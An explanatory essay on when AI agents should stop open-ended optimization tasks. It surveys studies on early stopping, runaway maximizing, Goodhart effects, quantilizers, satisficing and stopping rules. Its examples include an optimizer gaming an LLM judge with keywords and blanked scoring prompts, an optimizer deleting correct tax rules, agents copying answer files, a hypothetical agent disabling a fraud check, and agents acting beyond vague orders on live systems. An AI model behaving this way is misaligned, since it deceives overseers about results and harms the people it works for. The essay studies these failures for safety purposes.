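Budanaz and colleagues tested agents with and without a tool that reported the speedup of any version they tried. Agents with the tool could submit as often as they liked, while those without it had one submission and no feedback. The agents without the tool had 12% smaller speedups and 41% lower token costs.

The missing score seems to explain the difference in speed. Agents without the tool were also slower than agents that could check their score but submit only once, and allowing more submissions had no real effect on speed.

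Agents without a visible scale used fewer tokens, but this doesn't show that a scale keeps agents working. Checking the score, reading the result and responding to it all use tokens. The score also helps an agent choose the best version it has produced. To show that agents without a scale stopped sooner, the experiment would have to measure how long agents continued after their first successful version.

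The lower cost also makes it harder to call these stops premature. An engineer who needs the fastest possible program might pay for the extra work, but another might accept a somewhat smaller speedup to save 41% of the cost.

Even when agents have scores, they don't always use them well. Liu and colleagues followed 31 runs that each had at least two comparable correct versions. In ten of these, the agent submitted a version more than 5% slower than the best one it had tested, though some of these differences may be noise because most versions were timed only once. Of 70 revisions, 36 were faster than the version before and only 26 were the fastest so far in their run, so one failed attempt is a poor reason to stop.

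### Changing the order

Some of these experiments changed the wording of the task but not the requested speedup. Budanaz and colleagues presented programs as software repositories with a reported issue instead of giving the agent the code directly. Kimi-K2.7's speedups were 22% smaller with this presentation, but the average effect across three models was within the normal variation between runs.

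Deng and colleagues gave an agent instructions on how to find bottlenecks. On GSO, it achieved at least a 1.2-fold speedup on 68% of tasks, compared with 46% for OpenHands. But it matched the expert on only 17%, compared with 20% for OpenHands. The instructions may have helped the agent find some improvement, but they didn't bring more programs up to the expert's level.

Results from the two versions of Accelerate Bench suggest that a clearer standard may help agents. Liu and colleagues rewrote every task statement for the new version so that all included the reward formula. All ten agents with results under the same model name in both versions scored higher on the new one, and Hy3's average reward rose from 0.10 to 0.26. However, Liu and colleagues also fixed problems in the tests and changed the hardware, and they advise against comparing scores between versions. A fairer test would give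 the same agents the same programs and change only the instruction, for example from "make it faster" to "make it at least twice as fast".

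## Why agents go too far on open-ended tasks

An agent that stops at 479 ms has wasted an opportunity, but one that never stops can do damage. Suppose the shop's agent has already brought checkout latency down to 300 ms and carries on. It rents ever larger machines, and then it switches off the fraud check, which slows every payment slightly. This is runaway execution. The usual argument for expecting it goes like this:

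1. The agent treats the scale in its order as its objective, so lower latency is always better.
2. No level of latency counts as low enough.
3. Further reductions remain available.
4. Nothing else the agent takes into account outweighs the next reduction.
5. Therefore, the agent continues.

The first two premises are separate because an objective can have a limit. More food is better for a hungry person, but only up to a point. The conclusion is only that the agent continues, which is harmless as long as the reductions are worth having. But if the fourth premise is true, the agent won't stop when further reductions are no longer worth having.

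### Where the objective comes from

The wording of "reduce latency" gives little support to the first premise, since any reduction makes the description true. The wording of "optimize" supports it better. The behaviour of current agents is also evidence against the premise. On open-ended programming tasks, many stop at small speedups when larger ones are possible, which a maximizer would not do.

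But the objective can come from outside the agent. A runtime could answer every "I have finished" with "make it faster" until somebody interrupts it. The loop would then keep pushing latency down even if the model treated the work as complete each time. Deng and colleagues' runtime did this on a small scale when it sent agents back to work for up to five submissions. Evidence that models stop early when left alone is therefore little reassurance about how they behave in such loops.

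An agent can also continue without maximizing anything. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that judged their search results useless but kept querying the same failing source. An agent trying to maximize answer quality would have tried another source or given up. Telling the agents they could answer from their own knowledge made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It made Qwen3-8B stop sooner, but regardless of what it had found.

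Agents may also go too far simply because they repeat themselves. *DeLoop* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, AgentBench, in which agents that exceeded the task limit did so mainly because they repeated earlier content. So a long run doesn't show that an agent is pursuing a higher score. Agents also go too far on tasks with a clear endpoint. In an example from *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a verifying agent keeps rejecting the answers it receives, and the extra revisions can turn a success into a failure.

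### Do models keep a quantity within bounds?

The second premise, that no level counts as enough, is easiest to test on a task where too much is clearly bad. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on four such tasks in a simple text simulation. At each step, the model read a few numbers, replied with how much to consume or harvest, and received a reward.

- **One level to hold steady.** The model ate potatoes to keep an internal level near a target, while random changes pushed it up or down.
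- **Two levels to hold steady.** The model did the same for two independent levels, each with its own resource.
- **A renewable resource.** The model harvested potatoes that grew back more slowly if it took too many.
- **Two resources to balance.** The model could harvest ten units per step in total, and each further unit of a resource earned less than the last.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each ran ten 100-step trials of each task. Both were prompted to "optimise for the best rewards", but the rewards didn't favour endless accumulation. On the tasks with a target level, the reward fell when the level was too far above or below the target.

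Both models mostly succeeded when they had a single level to hold steady. They could recognize that the level was high enough and wait for it to fall, which is evidence against the second premise as a general claim about language models. When harvesting the renewable resource, GPT-4o mini took too little, and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much but never exhausted the supply.

The runaway patterns appeared when there were two quantities to manage. The table shows four of the failed runs that Pihlakas and Kuriakose published.

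| Model and task | What the model did | Result at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two levels | From step 31, usually raised its consumption of B by 5 units each time, up to 325 | B was 10,978 above its target of 100 |
| GPT-4o mini, two levels | From step 67, consumed 5 units of B at nearly every step | B was 131 above its target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, two resources | From step 11, put all ten units into A | 1,076 units of A and 154 of B |
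| GPT-4o mini, two resources, told that balance pays | From step 6, put all ten units into B | 125 units of A and 1,105 of B |

In the second of these runs, B was 48 above its target at step 62. The model let it fall to 31 by consuming almost none, then began to consume five units a step. Many of the other failures also followed a period of sensible behaviour, so they don't look like failures to understand the task. The failures are also relevant to the fourth premise. As the rewards for one resource fell in the last two runs, the other resource should have become more attractive, but the models ignored it.

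Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest two explanations. One, which they lean toward in places, is that language models are maximizers underneath. Under uncertainty, models may revert to an assumption from reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, that more reward always comes from more of the same. The other is that models may simply continue the pattern of their own recent replies, which fits the published runs at least as well. Ninety replies of "10,0" in a row are a repetition, and the accelerating run (15, 20, 25, 30) also follows a pattern that is easy to continue. Running the same tasks without showing the model its earlier replies would help to separate the two explanations. The current numbers are enough to choose the next action, so a model that was maximizing B should still do so.

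The experiments also don't show how common these failures are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say that some trials succeeded to the end and that models rarely recovered once they had gone wrong. They argue that averages would hide the patterns, since the failures begin at different steps and can involve either quantity. That is a good reason not to average the curves, but it doesn't justify leaving out a count of the failed trials. Anyone could make that count, because the raw data are public.

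Both models are also small and date from 2024, and no other group seems to have published a replication. The closest is *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven et al., 2025), which replicates a different study, in which several models share a limited resource. It found that older models benefited a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. BioBlue's results may therefore exaggerate the problem for current models, though nobody can tell by how much without rerunning the tasks.

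### Why late gains are worse than early ones

The third premise, that further gains remain available, often holds even though latency can't fall below the 150 ms that the bank needs to reply. The agent works on a measured figure, which it can often improve after the useful improvements have run out.

Suppose each millisecond saved is worth $20 a month to the shop, and switching off the fraud check would cost it $5,000 a month in stolen goods. The agent can make four changes, each taking about a day, and it always picks the one that saves the most milliseconds.

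| Change | Time saved | Latency afterwards | Monthly value of the change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a database index | 100 ms | 380 ms | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Store prices in memory | 40 ms | 340 ms | $800 | $2,800 |
| Switch off the fraud check | 30 ms | 310 ms | −$4,400 | −$1,600 |
| Compress the replies | 15 ms | 295 ms | $300 | −$1,300 |

Latency improves with every row, but the shop is best off after the second. The agent could have switched off the fraud check on the first day, but it made other changes first because they reduced latency more. The harmful change became the largest remaining saving only after those had been made. Legitimate improvements usually get smaller as work goes on, while the saving from a shortcut stays the same.

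This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of it, which tend to appear in this order as optimization gets stronger:

- **Regressional.** The option with the best score is usually partly lucky. If the agent measures 50 configurations once each and keeps the fastest, that configuration will probably be slower next time.
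- **Causal.** The measure and the goal may go together without one producing the other. Customers with good connections may both wait less and buy more, so a faster server would bring fewer extra sales than past figures suggest.
- **Extremal.** A connection that holds in the usual range can fail outside it. Sales figures for checkouts between 300 and 600 ms say little about one that the agent has stripped down to reach 160 ms.
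- **Adversarial.** Someone or something else has a reason to game the measure. If the agent ranks several helper agents by measured latency, one of them might speed up only the requests that come from the test.

Genuine gains tend to come before worthless ones, but not always. In Deng and colleagues' NumPy task, the biggest jump in speed was genuine and came with the third submission. An early gain can be worthless if the shortcut is the easiest option from the start.

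*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know beforehand where a measure will stop tracking the goal. Developers can't write down exactly what they want, and training never produces a model that fully satisfies even the objective they did write down. Without an exact description of these gaps, they can't calculate the point at which a higher score starts to mean a worse result. The paper concludes that the optimization of general-purpose AI systems needs a limit fixed on principle. This argument is about training such systems and only partly applies to an agent tuning a shop's checkout. The shop can't predict that point either, but it can watch sales and fraud losses and undo a change that makes either worse. This doesn't work if the damage is permanent or nobody measures it.

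### The loop that deleted correct tax rules

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on automatic loops that rewrote the prompts of agents for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. One language model proposed changes to a prompt, and another acted as a judge and scored the results. The loop set the objective by favouring changes that raised the score.

In the compliance work, the judge compared the agent's answers with labels that a program had derived from human reviewers' decisions. If a record lacked a particular piece of text, the program labelled the contract clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required, but the program labelled it compliant.

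The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge followed the false label it had been given and counted this as a false alarm. To fix the supposed mistake, the optimizing model deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt. The agent then agreed better with the labels but was worse at its job. In a single evaluation, the false label would have produced one wrong score, but here the loop changed the prompt in response, so the damage to the agent's ability was lasting.

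Two other cases from Wahi's loops show how a score can rise without any faulty label:

- The optimizer found that the judge favoured certain keywords and told the agent to begin every explanation with a passage full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent found defects no more accurately than before.
- In a loop that tuned a judge of code quality, the optimizer replaced the scoring instructions with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable to the scoring program, which filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. Since most human ratings were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the empty prompt as the best.

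Wahi's optimization runs typically lasted about five rounds and still produced false gains, so a small number of rounds doesn't guarantee safety. The risk depends on whether a false gain is easier to get than a real one. In some early tests, agents found files containing the expected answers and copied them, which gave a perfect score on 47 contract cases. Without access to the files, the same set-up scored 68.1%.

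These are one engineer's reports on his own systems, selected to show failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often such loops go wrong. The loops also produced real improvements. On the largest set, of 100 cases, one run raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases it worked with and by 10.5 points on the 19 that the optimizing model never saw. A loop that had only learned to exploit quirks of the 81 cases would have improved much less on the other 19, although a bias affecting every case could have raised both figures.

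### Would an endpoint be enough?

The obvious remedy is to make the second premise false by stating how much is enough. "Get latency below 300 ms" has an endpoint, so an agent that reaches 290 ms seems to have no reason to continue.

An AI may keep working even after it reaches a stated endpoint, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his example, an AI is told to make exactly one million paperclips and maximizes its expected success. After making them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that its memories are accurate. Counting again or building better instruments for counting would make success slightly more probable. If nothing else matters to the AI, both are always better than stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made the same point with the enchanted broom from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*,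 whose task is to fill a cauldron. Even when the cauldron looks full, adding water makes it a little more likely that it is full, so the broom keeps pouring.

Even with a target of less than 300 ms, the shop's agent could keep going like the broom. Suppose its latency measurements have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 ms, and it has no other information. A reading of 290 ms then makes it 84% likely that the true latency is below 300 ms. The probability rises to 97.7% at 280 ms, 99.87% at 270 ms and 99.997% at 260 ms. An agent that maximizes the probability of having met the target will therefore keep lowering latency, just as it would with no target. Certainty has a maximum in the linguists' sense, because "completely certain" is normal English, but no finite number of measurements will make the agent completely certain.

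The objection depends on the same premises as the original argument, except that the agent pursues certainty instead of lower latency. It assumes that the agent maximizes and that no drawback of continuing outweighs a tiny gain in probability. Even a small penalty for each further step would eventually make it stop. Current agents show little sign of this behaviour, and often report that they have finished when they haven't. GPT-6 Astra's tendency not to mark finished support tasks as complete looks a bit like it, but the model may only have been waiting for the customer to confirm the repair.

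It also matters whether the runtime or the agent decides that the threshold has been met. If the runtime ends the run at the first reading below 300 ms, even if that reading is a fluke, the threshold works as a stopping rule and nothing in the runtime maximizes certainty. The objection applies when meeting the threshold is part of the agent's goal and the agent judges for itself whether it has succeeded.

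One could tell the agent to accept any plan that is at least 95% likely to succeed. This removes the reward for further certainty, but it doesn't exclude extreme plans. Taking over every server in the company would also meet the threshold, and the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer a modest plan.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a way to make extreme plans unlikely without listing them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would cause a crash if that made the most money. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, picks at random from the better plans in a set that people have reason to trust.

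To define a quantilizer, we need a base distribution *D*, which gives the probability of each plan before any optimization, and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. *D* might describe the plans that human engineers would propose. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of *q*. It then chooses among these in proportion to their original probabilities:

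> probability of plan *a* = *D*(*a*) ÷ *q* if *a* is among the best fraction *q*, and 0 otherwise

If a plan lies on the boundary, the quantilizer counts only the part of its probability that falls within the top fraction *q*. So no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under *D*. Expected harm grows by at most the same factor, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. If engineers' plans cause an average loss of $500, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 causes an average loss of at most $5,000.

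Suppose engineers are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans for the checkout. One of them disables payment security, reaches 40 ms and costs the shop $500,000. Nine harmless plans reach 200 ms, 90 reach 300 ms, and the other 900 reach 420 ms.

| Fraction *q* | Plans to choose from | Average latency | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no optimization) | 1,000 | 407 ms | 0.1% | $500 |
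| 0.1 | Best 100 | 288 ms | 1% | $5,000 |
| 0.01 | Best 10 | 184 ms | 10% | $50,000 |
| 0.001 (a maximizer) | Best 1 | 40 ms | 100% | $500,000 |

With *q* = 0.1, average latency is nearly 120 ms lower than with no optimization, and the shop has a 99% chance of avoiding the disaster. The same limit partly addresses Bostrom's worry. Few engineers would propose taking over all the company's servers to guarantee a latency target, so a quantilizer would seldom do so either.

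The method sacrifices some performance, since a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 usually misses the nine harmless plans that reach 200 ms. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting the amount of optimization will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure. That forecast is about highly capable systems in general, though, and for one shop's checkout, giving up some speed to reduce the risk could easily be worth it.

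*Embedded Agency* raises the more basic question of where a trusted distribution *D* would come from. The limit on harm is only as good as *D*. If one engineer in ten would disable payment security, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could choose such a plan every time. Records of past work might provide a reasonable *D* for familiar jobs, but not for a task that nobody has done before.

Repetition also weakens the protection. In the example, a single choice with *q* = 0.1 carries a 1% risk of disaster. If an agent makes 100 such choices independently, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A quantilizer limits how hard the agent optimizes each choice, so the number of choices needs a separate limit.

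## Rules for stopping when the verb supplies none

An order such as "reduce checkout latency" can come with a stopping rule even though the verb has no endpoint. The person who gives the order can set a target or cap the time or money. They can also tell the agent to stop when the next gain would be worth less than the time and money it would take, stop when the gains level off, or come back and ask. These five rules can end the same job at very different points.

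### Five rules on one job

Suppose the shop's agent starts from 480 ms and makes five improvements in a fixed order. As before, each millisecond saved is worth $20 a month, which is also its total value because the shop will replace its checkout in a month. An hour of the agent's work costs $50, including the supervising engineer's time.

| Latency reached | Further hours | Time saved | Value | Cost | Net gain so far |
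|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 ms | 0.1 | 10 ms | $200 | $5 | $195 |
| 310 ms | 1 | 160 ms | $3,200 | $50 | $3,345 |
| 240 ms | 3 | 70 ms | $1,400 | $150 | **$4,595** |
| 225 ms | 12 | 15 ms | $300 | $600 | $4,295 |
| 221 ms | 40 | 4 ms | $80 | $2,000 | $2,375 |

The shop gains most if the agent stops at 240 ms. Going from there to 225 ms costs twice what it brings in, and going from 225 ms to 221 ms costs 25 times what it brings in.

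| Rule | Version used here | Stops at | Net gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Get below 300 ms | 240 ms | $4,595 | Ignores what each further gain costs |
| Cap | Work for 8 hours | 240 ms | $4,400 | Ignores the results |
| Next gain against its cost | Stop if the next improvement would cost more than it is worth | 240 ms | $4,595 | Needs a forecast and a price |
| Levelling off | Stop after an improvement of less than 5% | 470 ms | $195 | Mistakes a slow start for the end |
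| Asking | Ask the engineer after each improvement, at $25 a question | 240 ms | $4,520 | Takes up the engineer's time |

The target gives the best result here partly by luck. If it were "below 320 ms", the agent would stop at 310 ms and miss an improvement that costs $150 and brings in $1,400. If it were "below 200 ms", the agent would still be working after 56 hours. People who set a target before the work starts seldom know how hard each figure will be to reach. It is also safer for the runtime to check whether the target has been met, since an agent that maximizes its certainty of success may keep working after meeting it.

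A cap works even when nobody can measure the result, but it can end the work at a bad moment. In the eight-hour version, the agent spends the last 3.9 hours on an improvement it doesn't finish. With a one-hour cap, it would stop at 470 ms, six minutes before the largest gain.

Comparing the next gain with its cost is the textbook answer in economics, and it works well if the figures are right. The table assumes that the agent can foresee that the step to 225 ms will take 12 hours. An agent that expects each improvement to go as well as the last would continue after saving 70 ms in three hours, a gain worth about $467 an hour. It would stop only at 225 ms, $300 worse off than if it had stopped at 240 ms. The price put on each millisecond matters just as much. If the shop kept its checkout for a year, the step to 225 ms would be worth $3,600, and stopping at 240 ms would be a mistake.

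The rule can also reject a step that makes a larger gain possible. Suppose the step to 470 ms took ten hours and the step to 310 ms was impossible without it. The agent would refuse to spend $500 on a gain of $200, although the two steps together cost $550 and bring in $3,400.

Waiting for the gains to level off needs no price, but it needs a sensible definition of "level". The step from 480 ms to 470 ms is only a 2% improvement, so stopping at the first gain below 5% would end the work just before the two best improvements. Programmers often guard against this by waiting for several small gains in a row. Here, waiting for two gains below 5% would keep the agent working past 221 ms. Measuring gains per hour would be better. If the agent stops once it is saving less than 5 ms an hour, it ends at 225 ms, because it has to work the 12 hours to find out how little they save.

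The engineer's answer depends on when the agent asks. Before the work starts, the engineer might name 200 ms because nobody yet knows what is possible. At 240 ms, the agent can offer a specific choice, such as whether to spend about 12 more hours to save perhaps 15 ms. The $25 also leaves out any delay while the agent waits for an answer.

### Taking the first result that is good enough

A target doesn't have to be arbitrary. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes how people who lack the information to find the best option can still choose sensibly. They divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, look at the options in turn, and take the first satisfactory one. This is called satisficing, and psychologists call the dividing line the aspiration level.

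Simon's example is someone selling a house who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Offers often arrive one at a time, so a seller who would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 may still have to accept or refuse $16,000 before seeing the next offer.

Satisficing can save a lot of effort. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions, in which the next sixteen moves could go in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

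Simon proposed that the aspiration level rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they find them hard to get. If no buyer offers $15,000, the seller eventually settles for less, so people nearly always find a satisfactory option. They can also keep their standard and look at a wider range of options. Simon considered people who rely more on widening the search to be more persistent.

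He also worked out what a fully informed seller would do. Each day's minimum price should equal what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $10,000, $14,000 or $18,000, and a dealer will pay $12,000 on the last day. One day before the end, the seller should accept anything above $12,000. Two days before the end, a seller who refuses can expect

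> ($12,000 + $14,000 + $18,000) ÷ 3 = $14,667

and should therefore hold out for $18,000. The minimum price falls as the deadline approaches.

This calculation requires the odds of every future offer, which sellers rarely know. Simon thought that a real seller would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. He likewise noted that people could calculate how persistent to be if they knew the cost of finding another option, but that they generally don't.

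An agent could set its aspiration level from earlier jobs. If it has brought ten similar checkouts down to about 250 ms in a few hours each, 250 ms is a reasonable standard for the next one. This is better than having the agent decide for itself what counts as its best, which is what people do when told to do their best.

Within a single job, however, a moving standard is risky. The agent never finishes if the standard rises after every success, and if it falls after every difficulty, the agent can accept 470 ms after one bad hour when a more persistent agent would have tried something else.

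### When only the best result counts

Simon's seller loses each offer by refusing it. The problem is easier for someone who can go back to an earlier option. Weitzman (1979) solved this version in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, where a searcher, Pandora, faces a set of closed boxes. She pays a fee to open each box and see the prize inside, and she may keep only the best prize she has found. She has to decide which box to open next and when to stop.

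Suppose Pandora already has a prize worth *z* and could open one more box, which costs *c* and contains an unknown prize *X*. If she stops, she keeps *z*. If she opens the box, she keeps the larger of *X* and *z* but pays *c*. The two choices are equally good when

> *z* = E[max(*X*, *z*)] − *c*

where E stands for the average over the possible prizes. The larger of *X* and *z* is *z* plus whatever *X* adds to it, so max(*X*, *z*) = *z* + max(*X* − *z*, 0). Subtracting *z* from both sides leaves

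> *c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)]

The *z* that solves this equation is the box's reservation value. At that value, the average improvement from opening the box exactly covers the cost. If a box costs 5 to open and has a 25% chance of containing a prize of 40, and is otherwise empty, then

> 5 = 0.25 × (40 − *z*), so *z* = 40 − 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20

With a prize of 10 in hand, opening the box adds 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 on average, which is more than the cost of 5. With a prize of 30, it adds only 2.5, so Pandora should leave the box closed.

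Weitzman proved that she does best by always opening the box with the highest reservation value and stopping when her best prize exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. This can mean starting with a box that looks worse. In his example, a company can research two technologies but will use only one:

- **Alpha** costs 15 to research and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances.
- **Omega** costs 20 and saves 240 with a 20% chance, and otherwise nothing.

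The company should research omega first, even though alpha is much better on average, because omega's reservation value is 140 and alpha's is 70, leaving out the interest charges in Weitzman's version. Starting with omega gains the company 78 on average, compared with 75 if it starts with alpha. The search ends if omega succeeds, and the company can still turn to alpha if it fails.

The rule fits an agent that tries several database systems when the shop will use only one, but not the latency series, where the shop keeps every improvement and the savings add up. Suppose the shop already has gains worth 30 and could pay 5 for a 25% chance of adding 40. The average gain is 10, so the shop should go ahead, whereas Pandora, who keeps only her best prize, would stop at 30. Weitzman warned that the rule can fail if the searcher collects some of the rewards before the search ends. *A more general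 Pandora's rule?* (2015) says that his model leaves out an important class of problems, those in which the payoff depends on all the prizes.

Generating several answers to the same question and keeping the best one fits the box model well. The usual method, Best-of-N, generates a fixed number of answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest. This wastes computation when an early answer is excellent. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treated each new answer as another identical box and stopped generating once the best score so far passed the reservation value.

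The program by Kalayci and colleagues estimates the odds of a better answer from the scores so far. It sets its estimate of the reservation value high so that it keeps generating answers while it has few scores. They tested the method on 200 prompts with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than Best-of-N for the same quality, with the largest reductions at the strictest standards.

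In that comparison, the user set the standard directly by choosing how close an answer had to come to the top 1% of the model's own answers to the prompt. Kalayci and colleagues recommend this version when people know what is good enough but can't put a value on further gains. Quality here means the reward model's score, so an answer that scored well because of a quirk in the reward model would count as good.

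### "As low as reasonably practicable"

For more than 75 years, British safety law has had to give "reduce" an endpoint. An employer can nearly always reduce a risk further, but can't eliminate it without stopping the work. The law therefore requires employers to reduce many risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Like "to under 200 ms", this phrase describes a final state, but it gives no figure.

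In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained what "reasonably practicable" means. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a legal advice charity, an owner who failed to secure them could escape liability only by proving that doing so wasn't reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it on the other. The owner was excused only if there was "a gross disproportion between them".

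This is stricter than comparing a gain with its cost. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that employers must take a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. In one extreme example, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

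One could write the rule as

> take the measure unless cost > *k* × benefit

but the law doesn't fix *k*. HSE lists some rules of thumb, which allow costs of up to 3 times the benefit for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high ones. It has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross.

With *k* = 3, the shop's agent would have to continue to 225 ms, because that step costs only twice its value. It could then stop, because the next step costs 25 times its value. A slow checkout hardly warrants a rule this strict, but an order to reduce the risk of deleting customers' data might. The rule also requires whoever wants to stop to justify stopping, which would suit an agent that tends to stop too early.

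Inspectors usually judge whether an employer has reduced risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) by comparing its precautions with good practice, not by calculation. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) settles what counts as good practice in discussion with employers, unions and others. HSE says ALARP doesn't require endless improvement. Employers should review new methods from time to time, but they don't have to adopt the best available controls, and an older plant may not need to meet modern standards. ALARP therefore gives "reduce" an endpoint, though that endpoint can move when technology or knowledge changes.

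### Stopping rules built into agents

Researchers have begun to train agents to judge when to stop. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) taught small language models to recognize when they had enough information to answer a question. One task was medical diagnosis, in which a simulated doctor questioned a simulated patient. After each answer, a separate model tried to make the diagnosis, and the researchers recorded how often it succeeded.

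They looked for moments when a single question and answer raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled these conversations "terminate". They then replaced that last exchange with a less useful one that brought the success rate below 30%, and labelled the altered conversation "continue". The two conversations were otherwise identical, so the model had to learn which information made the difference. The training also included reasons for each decision, written by another language model.

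Without such pairs, the model learned a poor shortcut, stopping when the conversation had gone on for long. With them, it tended to stop just after the decisive answer. On 102 original and altered conversations, the untrained model decided correctly 57% of the time and the model trained on pairs 85%. Adding the written reasons lowered this to 66%, although Liu, Qu and colleagues found signs that the reasons helped the model generalize. The full method also did better than its rivals on skin diseases, which were not in its training, and on competition mathematics.

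Every label came from a problem with a known answer, such as a diagnosis. An optimization result such as 240 ms has no correct value to compare it with. One could train an agent on records of which results engineers had accepted, but it would learn those engineers' standards, which might not suit another team.

Other work changes the runtime instead of the model. *openJiuwen* (openJiuwen Team, Huawei, 2026) describes a "Goal Mode" that runs two separate checks after each round of work. An evaluator decides whether the agent should continue, has completed the task or can't make progress, and the runtime checks whether the agent has reached a limit on attempts, time or resources. The run ends when the evaluator gives any verdict except "continue" or when the agent reaches a limit.

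The separation keeps a run that hits its cap from being counted as a success. If the shop's agent ran out of time at 310 ms, the record would show that it had reached its limit, not that it had finished. The evaluator can be the agent itself, a separate process or a combination of the two. With GPT-5.6 Sol, openJiuwen solved 87% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, but the team didn't measure how much Goal Mode contributed. Those tasks also have tests that define success, so the result provides little evidence about orders with no endpoint.

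### Proof that the work is finished

A stricter approach is to make the agent prove that it has finished. Jason Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls this Evidence-Carrying Termination. The agent submits a certificate that links each claim in its answer to records of what its tools returned. A program then checks that the records exist and that the tool calls succeeded and covered the right subject and period. It also repeats any calculations. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

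For the shop, a claim that latency is now 290 ms would have to cite measurements of the right service taken after the last change.

Liu tested the method on data tasks set in invented worlds, such as looking up figures and adding them. In 66 runs that began with the work unfinished, agents under this rule never stopped without support for their answer. With a controller modelled on an existing agent system, they stopped without support in 40 of the 66. When Liu gave a language model the whole record and let it decide, they did so in 18, but the model also rejected finished work in 21 of 66 other runs.

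The stricter rule didn't reduce the number of properly finished tasks. Agents completed 97 of 132 runs with support under the new rule and 92 of 132 under the controller, a difference that could be due to chance. Each run took 0.9 more turns on average and cost about a quarter of a cent more. Liu planted mostly faults of the kinds the program was designed to catch, which favours the method. On three kinds of fault that were not in the original design, agents still made no unsupported stops in 18 runs under the new rule, compared with 6 in 18 under the controller.

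The program compares each certificate with a list of requirements that somebody wrote beforehand. Jason Liu points out that this list can omit an important requirement. If the list requires only that latency be lower than before, a certificate for 479 ms passes.

Better evidence can't solve this problem. Suppose engineers at two companies each tell an agent to reduce checkout latency, and both agents prove that it fell from 480 ms to 310 ms. The first engineer is testing a new cache and wants to see any lasting drop, while the second needs latency below 300 ms. The first task is finished and the second isn't, although the records are identical. More measurements would make the 310 ms figure more certain, but an agent couldn't learn from them which result its engineer wanted.

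Letting the agent write the requirements itself wouldn't help, since it could choose "below 480 ms" and then prove that it had succeeded. Evidence about the engineer, such as old messages or a contract, is more useful because it might reveal a figure the engineer already has in mind, such as 300 ms. If the engineer has never considered how much is enough, somebody has to choose a figure.

### Guessing instead of asking

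The obvious solution is for the agent to ask, but agents often guess instead. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with UnderspecBench, a set of 69 routine software operations jobs, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. Each job was worded in 32 ways, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked without human confirmation, so they had only their own judgement to rely on when an order was vague.

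Across five combinations of model and agent software, the agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 56% to 68% of cases, or 27% to 46% of all runs. The agents did worst when the target was described most vaguely. When an order named its target exactly, 68% of the actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 9% when it said something like "the old one" and several candidates fitted.

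Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

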